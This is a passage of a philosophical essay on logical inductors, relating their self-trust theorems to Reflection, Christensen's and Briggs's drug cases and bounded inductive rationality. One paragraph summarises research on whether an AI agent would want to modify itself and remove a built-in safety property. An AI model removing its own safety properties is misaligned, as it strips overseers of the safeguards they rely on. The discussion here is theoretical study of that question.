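Nothing is wrong with the later prices here. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, someone who knows exactly what the market will charge for Lₙ knows more than the market can use when it sets that price. A soft condition conveys the later price with only limited precision. With a threshold of 0.5 and a width of 0.02, a later price of 0.5001 gets a weight of just 0.005. Both sides of the inequality then shrink to zero, and the theorem holds. With a threshold of 0.49 and a width of 0.005, every later price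 close to 0.5 gets full weight. The left side is then about 0.5 and the right side about 0.49, and the theorem again holds.

The theorem also shows how close to 0.5 the later price has to be. Lₙ is false whenever that price is above 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5 the left side of Self-Trust is zero and the expected weight on the right must tend to zero. This is true for any width that a program can write down in time, including 2⁻ⁿ, which on day 30 is less than a billionth of a dollar. So in the long run the market expects any excess over 50 cents to be tiny even by that standard.

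### When the later price is known only roughly

Self-Trust gives a lower bound, whereas Reflection gives an exact number. The version under conditionals comes closer to giving one. Garrabrant and colleagues apply it to prices above a threshold, but one can also choose a weight that picks out later prices near r.

Let wₘ be a soft indicator for "the price of Aₙ on day m is between r − ε and r + ε". It is zero outside this band, rises over a short distance inside each edge, and is 1 in the middle. Taking 1(Aₙ) as the quantity, the theorem gives

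Eₙ(1(Aₙ) × wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(Aₙ) × wₘ)

Wherever the weight isn't zero, the later price is between r − ε and r + ε. The right side must therefore lie between (r − ε) × Eₙ(wₘ) and (r + ε) × Eₙ(wₘ), again with a vanishing error. Dividing by the expected weight gives

r − ε ≲ Eₙ(1(Aₙ) × wₘ) / Eₙ(wₘ) ≲ r + ε

The ratio in the middle is a soft version of the probability of Aₙ given that its later price will be near r. So in the limit, a logical inductor obeys Reflection to within any fixed ε > 0.

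For example, suppose r is 0.70, ε is 0.05, and the expected weight is 0.2. A ticket that pays wₘ dollars if Aₙ is true must then cost between 13 and 15 cents. A price of 8 cents would imply that a later price of about 70 cents for Aₙ is an overreaction, and a trader could profit much as van Fraassen's bookie does.

The division is legitimate only if the expected weight stays above some fixed positive number as n grows. By the theorem, the error before dividing shrinks to zero, but dividing by a small weight magnifies it. If the error is 0.001, the ratio can be wrong by 0.005 when the expected weight is 0.2, but by 2 when the expected weight is 0.0005, which is too large an error to constrain a probability.

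Van Fraassen's bookie faced a similar problem when the person thought they were very unlikely to have a particular future credence, and he solved it by raising the stakes. A trader can do the same if the weight is small but fixed. But if the weight shrinks towards zero, the stakes have to grow without limit, and so do the trader's possible losses while its bets are open.

For the same reason, one can't usually recover exact Reflection by narrowing the band each day. If the market expects later prices to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, a band 0.1 wide has an expected weight of nearly 0.1, but the expected weight of a band 1/n wide tends to zero. Narrowing works only if the market expects its later prices to concentrate around r.

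### Why the market can still change its mind

Only someone who never changes her mind, as Calcification requires, is safe from Christensen's prescient bookie. The trader in the hedge trades without access to the later price, and it makes no profit if today's price equals today's expectation of that price.

Consider again the sentence that the digit of pi in position 2ⁿ is a 7, and suppose its price on day n is close to 10 cents. Let f(n) be a day by which the market has incorporated the answer. The price will then be close to either zero or $1, so a large change is almost certain. A prescient bookie would make about 90 cents if the digit was a 7 and about 10 cents if it wasn't. But the expected later price is 0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × $0, or 10 cents, so the market satisfies No Expected Net Update. A polynomial-time trader can't tell on day n which way the price will go.

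A limited form of Calcification does follow. Preemptive Learning implies that if some program can calculate the price on day f(n) in time polynomial in n, today's price must already be close to it. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar point about a market that knows what its later prices will be. The requirement is reasonable because the market should already have made any change that anyone could have calculated in advance.

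Complete Calcification is impossible for a logical inductor. Two other theorems in *Logical Induction* imply that the price of a sentence tends to $1 if the sentence is provable and to something less if it isn't. If prices never changed, every theorem would cost exactly $1 from the first day, and every other sentence would cost less. One could then find out whether a given sentence was provable by running the market's program for one day. This would settle whether any given program eventually halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

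### Comparison with Total Trust

Self-Trust has the same threshold form as Total Trust, which Dorst and colleagues proved equivalent to Value. But Self-Trust covers only sentences, and if Total Trust is limited to claims, a person can expect a loss now from a bet that she is sure to favour later.

The version under conditionals closes this gap. Let the weight be a soft indicator for "the later estimate of Xₙ is above t". The same reasoning as before then gives

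Eₙ(Xₙ × wₘ) ≳ t × Eₙ(wₘ)

for any quantity between 0 and 1, and one can rescale any other bounded quantity to fit. The bet in Dorst and colleagues' counterexample pays between −$13 and $29, so adding 13 and dividing by 42 is enough. A logical inductor can't keep making that mistake about an efficiently generated sequence of such bets.

Someone who doesn't know her own credences can satisfy Total Trust while violating the two-sided condition near r. Logical inductors satisfy that condition because their estimates of their own current prices become accurate in the limit.

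But they don't satisfy Total Trust, because its threshold is sharp. Suppose that on day f(n) the market can buy a $1 ticket on Lₙ for 50 cents, and does so if its price for Lₙ is at least 50 cents. It buys only when Lₙ is false, so it loses 50 cents whenever it buys. On day n, the market's probability that it will buy is about 50 percent, so its expected loss is about 25 cents if it leaves the decision until day f(n) and zero if it refuses now. This violates Value. If the market instead bought a fraction of the ticket that rose gradually from zero to one as its price rose from 50 cents to 52, the expected loss would shrink to zero.

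### Trusting later choices

No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to extend the four theorems. *Math for AI safety*, from September 2026, still presents the 2016 criterion as an answer to logical uncertainty. The most closely related recent research is about trusting later choices rather than later prices.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask when an agent that could modify its later self would not want to. They ask because a safety property built into an AI system is of little use if the system will want to remove it. They require that an agent's trust not depend on predicting what its later self will do, since a later self that has to think before it acts may be unpredictable. The hedge against a future price works without a forecast, so it meets the same requirement.

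Demski and colleagues prove one theorem about agents that follow a form of updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned about its situation. Under two assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The first is that its success depends only on how it behaves, not on how it reaches its decisions. The second is that if a complete plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each step of that plan also looks at least as good as the agent's own choice. They find the result unsatisfying because the second assumption is close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, so they replace it with several narrower assumptions.

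In logical induction, by contrast, trust in later prices follows from resisting traders and doesn't have to be assumed. A follow-up paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to extend this advantage to choices. It replaces an agent that knows every logical fact with one that relies on a logical inductor, and argues that any benefit the agent sees in modifying itself averages out to zero over time. The argument needs no separate assumption of self-trust, but it needs assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations affect one another.

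## Whether the trader test condemns justified self-distrust

Someone who expects to take LSQ is right to distrust her future credences. A market version of this case suggests that the trader test doesn't condemn such distrust, and so doesn't share the flaw that Christensen found in van Fraassen's Dutch book. The four self-trust theorems seem to rule out such distrust, because they require a logical inductor's current prices to agree with the prices it expects later. Garrabrant and colleagues' "Logical Induction" doesn't discuss such cases. The market examples below are new, but they rely only on that paper's definitions and theorems.

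### A drug every hundred days

The slow program from the earlier example outputs only 0, 1 or 2. Let Bₖ be the sentence "on input k, the output is 3". Every Bₖ is false, and the list of theorems will eventually refute each one, though perhaps only after a very long calculation.

Suppose we drug a logical inductor by adding a rule that sets the published price of Bₖ on day 100k to 99 cents. The rule overwrites only that price, and the inductor goes on calculating as before.

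The day before each dose, the market still prices Bₖ at about 1 cent, because a logical inductor learns that these sentences are false. It also learns to predict the drug's effect, because its own program contains the rule, which makes the sentence "tomorrow's price of Bₖ will be 99 cents" easy to prove. Today's price is therefore 98 cents below the market's correct expectation of tomorrow's price, which violates the expectation form of Reflection every hundred days.

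Two traders can profit from this:

| | Buys early and sells late | Trades only on drugged days |
|---|---|---|
| Day before the dose | Buys a share of Bₖ for 1 cent | Does nothing |
| Drugged day | Sells it for 99 cents | Sells a share of Bₖ for 99 cents |
| When the list refutes Bₖ | Has nothing left to settle | Owes nothing on the share |
| Profit | 98 cents | 99 cents |

The first trader has its profit by the end of the drugged day, whether or not Bₖ is true. The second has to wait until Bₖ is refuted, since it would owe $1 if Bₖ were true. It keeps only one bet open at a time to limit its possible losses, so it is never more than 1 cent behind. Both traders' profits grow without limit, so both exploit the market.

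### Which price is at fault

The first trader's strategy doesn't count against the early price, even though it profits from the gap between the two days. The share it buys for 1 cent is worthless, so that purchase loses a cent, and the trader makes all its money by selling at 99. It buys early only as a hedge, so that it doesn't have to wait for a refutation.

No polynomial-time trader can exploit this market without trading at drugged prices. If one did, every price it traded at would be a price of the original inductor. Its orders might depend on drugged prices, but those are always 99 cents, so a copy with that number written into its program could trade with the original inductor instead. The copy would place the same orders at the same prices and make the same unlimited profit, which is impossible against a logical inductor.

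If the early price stayed at exactly 1 cent forever, a trader could sell at that price, wait for each refutation and make a cent every time. The trader could exploit the early doubt only because it was too weak, so a logical inductor's price for these sentences must keep falling towards zero.

### One drugged day

The trader test does not apply to Christensen's example, which involves a single dose, because a logical inductor remains one no matter how we change its prices on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem Closure under Finite Perturbations, and illustrate it by setting every price to zero on the 23rd day.

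Suppose the drug acts only on day 100. The first trader makes 98 cents once, and the second makes 99 cents once. With a million shares, the first would make $980,000, but a trader exploits the market only if its profits grow without bound. The market therefore passes the test despite the drugged price.

The market would also pass if it had raised its price for B₁ to 99 cents on day 99 because of the drug. So the test doesn't favour the market that didn't rely on its later price over the one that did. Van Fraassen's bookie, by contrast, reaches a verdict after two days, but that verdict is wrong in the drug case.

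### What the theorems take for granted

The self-trust theorems don't apply to the market that takes the drug every hundred days, because it is not a logical inductor. They all assume that no polynomial-time trader exploits the whole sequence of prices, including the later prices that the market is supposed to trust. Similarly, Qualified Reflection requires a person to defer to her later credences only if she is certain that she will reach them by conditionalizing on true evidence.

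The two conditions differ in that Qualified Reflection depends on what the person believes about her future, while the theorems depend on the actual later prices. Qualified Reflection therefore exempts someone who will always conditionalize but suspects that she won't, whereas the theorems don't exempt a market with groundless suspicions. Suppose an inductor is never drugged, but its prices allow for a dose every hundred days. The day before each suspected dose, it charges 50 cents for a ticket that pays the next day's price of Bₖ, which turns out to be about 1 cent. A trader who sells the ticket makes about 49 cents each time, so a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake forever. Briggs excuses a person who loses 2 cents by betting on a mistaken suspicion about her own credences, but the trader test excuses her only if she eventually stops making such bets.

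Some later beliefs may come from either a drug or good evidence. In a second version of the LSQ case, Briggs supposes that God might announce that the person can fly. The announcement would justify a credence of 0.99, but the drug would make the person believe she had heard it even if she hadn't. Without the announcement, her evidence supports a credence of only 0.001. If she thinks a real announcement and a drugged illusion are equally likely, her current credence that she can fly, given that her later credence will be 0.99, should be the average of 0.99 and 0.001, or about 0.5.

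A logical inductor would make this correction on the later day instead. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a calibration theorem for sequences of sentences that the axioms prove or refute. If the proportion of true sentences among those a logical inductor prices near 99 cents converges, it converges to near 99 percent. If half of those sentences kept turning out false, the market would have to lower the later price itself, leaving no error for the earlier price to correct.

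In the theorems, "tomorrow's price" means the output of a program, which is a mathematical fact. If the program's correct output is 1 cent, but a cosmic ray hits the computer overnight and the screen shows 99 cents, tomorrow's price is still 1 cent. A logical inductor can therefore trust its later prices and doubt what the screen will show. LSQ is more like the cosmic ray than like a rule in the program, since the person who takes it does not regard its effects as part of her way of reasoning.

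### The married couple as a market

Christensen could reply that none of this explains why prices on different days should cohere. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence G. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's price for G must settle strictly between zero and $1, but different inductors can settle on different prices. If we give their program an extra trader that has $100 to spend on G whenever it costs less than 90 cents, the price will settle at 90 cents or more. Adding a similar seller instead can bring it down to 10 cents or less.

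Suppose a husband has the first kind of inductor and his wife has the second, and his final price for G is 90 cents while hers is 10. They publish a single market, with his prices on odd days and hers on even days. A trader can buy G from her for about 10 cents, sell it to him the next day for about 90, and repeat this forever. This trader exploits their joint market, although no polynomial-time trader exploits either of them alone. Unlike in the case of the drugged prices, a refutation can't show which of them is wrong.

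This supports Christensen's diagnosis. The definition of exploitation adds up a trader's gains from all days, just as the bookie's case against the couple adds up the losses to their joint account. The definition does not justify treating a person's beliefs on different days as sharing an account.

The case against Christensen is stronger for sentences that the list of theorems will eventually settle. The trader who sells only on drugged days compares a price with the truth, not with an earlier price, so it would make the same profit if the market had no early prices. Husband and wife will also come to agree about every such sentence, even though they have no duty to match each other. Both their prices will approach the correct value, which is $1 if the list proves the sentence and zero if it refutes it.

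For sentences like G, a defender of coherence over time can appeal to another theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's final prices form a coherent probability distribution over all the consistent ways of settling what the axioms leave open. The couple's joint market has no final price for G, so its prices can't form such a distribution. This is a reason to want prices to settle, but only for someone who already wants the prices on different days to form a single opinion. Christensen asks why they should, and for sentences like G the trader test assumes an answer.

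### Worlds where the price is different

Briggs's suppositional test relies on possible worlds where the person has different credences, so it is hard to apply to a market whose prices come from a program. If the program outputs 1 cent on day 100, there is no possible world in which the same program outputs 99 cents, just as there is none in which 7 is even.

Suppose the drug acts on day 100k only if the digit of pi in position 2ᵏ is even, and the market can't calculate the digit in time. The day before, it gives a probability of 0.5 to a price of 99 cents for Bₖ tomorrow, and it prices Bₖ at 1 cent on that condition. Van Fraassen's bookie makes two bets:

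1. He pays the market 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if Bₖ is true. The market refunds him unless tomorrow's price is 99 cents.
2. He sells the market a ticket for 49 cents that pays 98 cents if tomorrow's price is 99 cents.

The digit turns out to be odd, so there is no drug. The market refunds the cent and loses 49 cents on the second ticket.

If only mathematically possible worlds count, the digit is odd in all of them, so the market loses 49 cents in every one. The market is then incoherent by Briggs's test, even though it only suspected that it might be drugged. Anna Mahtani raised a similar difficulty by adding to what a person knows about her own credences, but here the difficulty arises without the market learning anything new about itself.

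The obvious repair is to count as possible every world that the list of theorems has not yet ruled out, as Garrabrant and colleagues do when they value a trader's shares. On the day of the bets, these include a world where the digit is even, the price is 99 cents and Bₖ is false. In that world the same two bets would leave the market 50 cents ahead, so by this test they show only self-doubt. Once the digit is on the list, that world is ruled out and the same bets count as incoherent.

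Always judging bets on the day they are made would settle the matter, but it would also excuse some ordinary incoherence. In the boat-race example, it would excuse the person who hasn't yet worked out that the third sentence means "red or blue". So for a reasoner with limited time, the line between incoherence and self-doubt depends on how much the reasoner has worked out.

### An agent without a bookie

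Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, replace the bookie with simple advisers, which they call hypotheses. An agent faces a series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In each round it picks an option and estimates its reward. Every hypothesis is a program with limited running time that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

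- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- **Fair tests.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep trying its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those trials fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

A hypothesis doesn't need access to the agent's present credences, future credences or rule for changing them. It only has to make promises it can keep. As with traders, the agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses. If a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it.

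Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always guarantees a certain reward, and a fast program can identify that option, the agent's average reward will be at least the guaranteed average. They interpret this as protection against schemes for extracting money.

The paper doesn't discuss drugs, but its definitions treat frequent and rare doses differently. Suppose that on drugged rounds the agent can keep 99 cents or spend it on a ticket that pays $1 if Bₖ is true. The drug makes it certain of Bₖ, so it buys the ticket and estimates that it will get $1, but Bₖ is false and it gets nothing. In all other rounds, its only option is a fixed reward, which it estimates correctly. If every hundredth round is drugged, it overestimates by an average of 1 cent per round and fails the first requirement.

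Suppose instead that the drug acts only on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. By round 1,000,000 the agent has overestimated by $6 in total, which is less than a thousandth of a cent per round, and the average keeps shrinking towards zero. Fair tests don't catch the error either, because no hypothesis can promise more than $1 on the drugged rounds. The agent can therefore meet both requirements while making the same mistake infinitely often. A market drugged on the same rounds would fail the trader test, because a trader that sold at 99 cents and waited for refutations would still make unlimited profit.

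The theory also has no counterpart to the self-trust theorems. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether some stronger version of their criterion would imply coherence properties like those of logical inductors. The criterion is also myopic, since it judges each choice only by the reward in that round, not by its effects on later rounds.

This matters for an agent that wants to protect itself. Suppose the drug acts every hundredth round, and in the round before, the agent can either keep $1 or pay 1 cent of it to lock its wallet until the drug wears off. Locking the wallet saves 99 cents in the next round. But an agent that always pays for the lock gets 99 cents when $1 was guaranteed, so its average reward stays a hundredth of a cent below the guaranteed average. The agent can expect to be drugged and still meet the criterion, but it fails if it keeps paying for protection.
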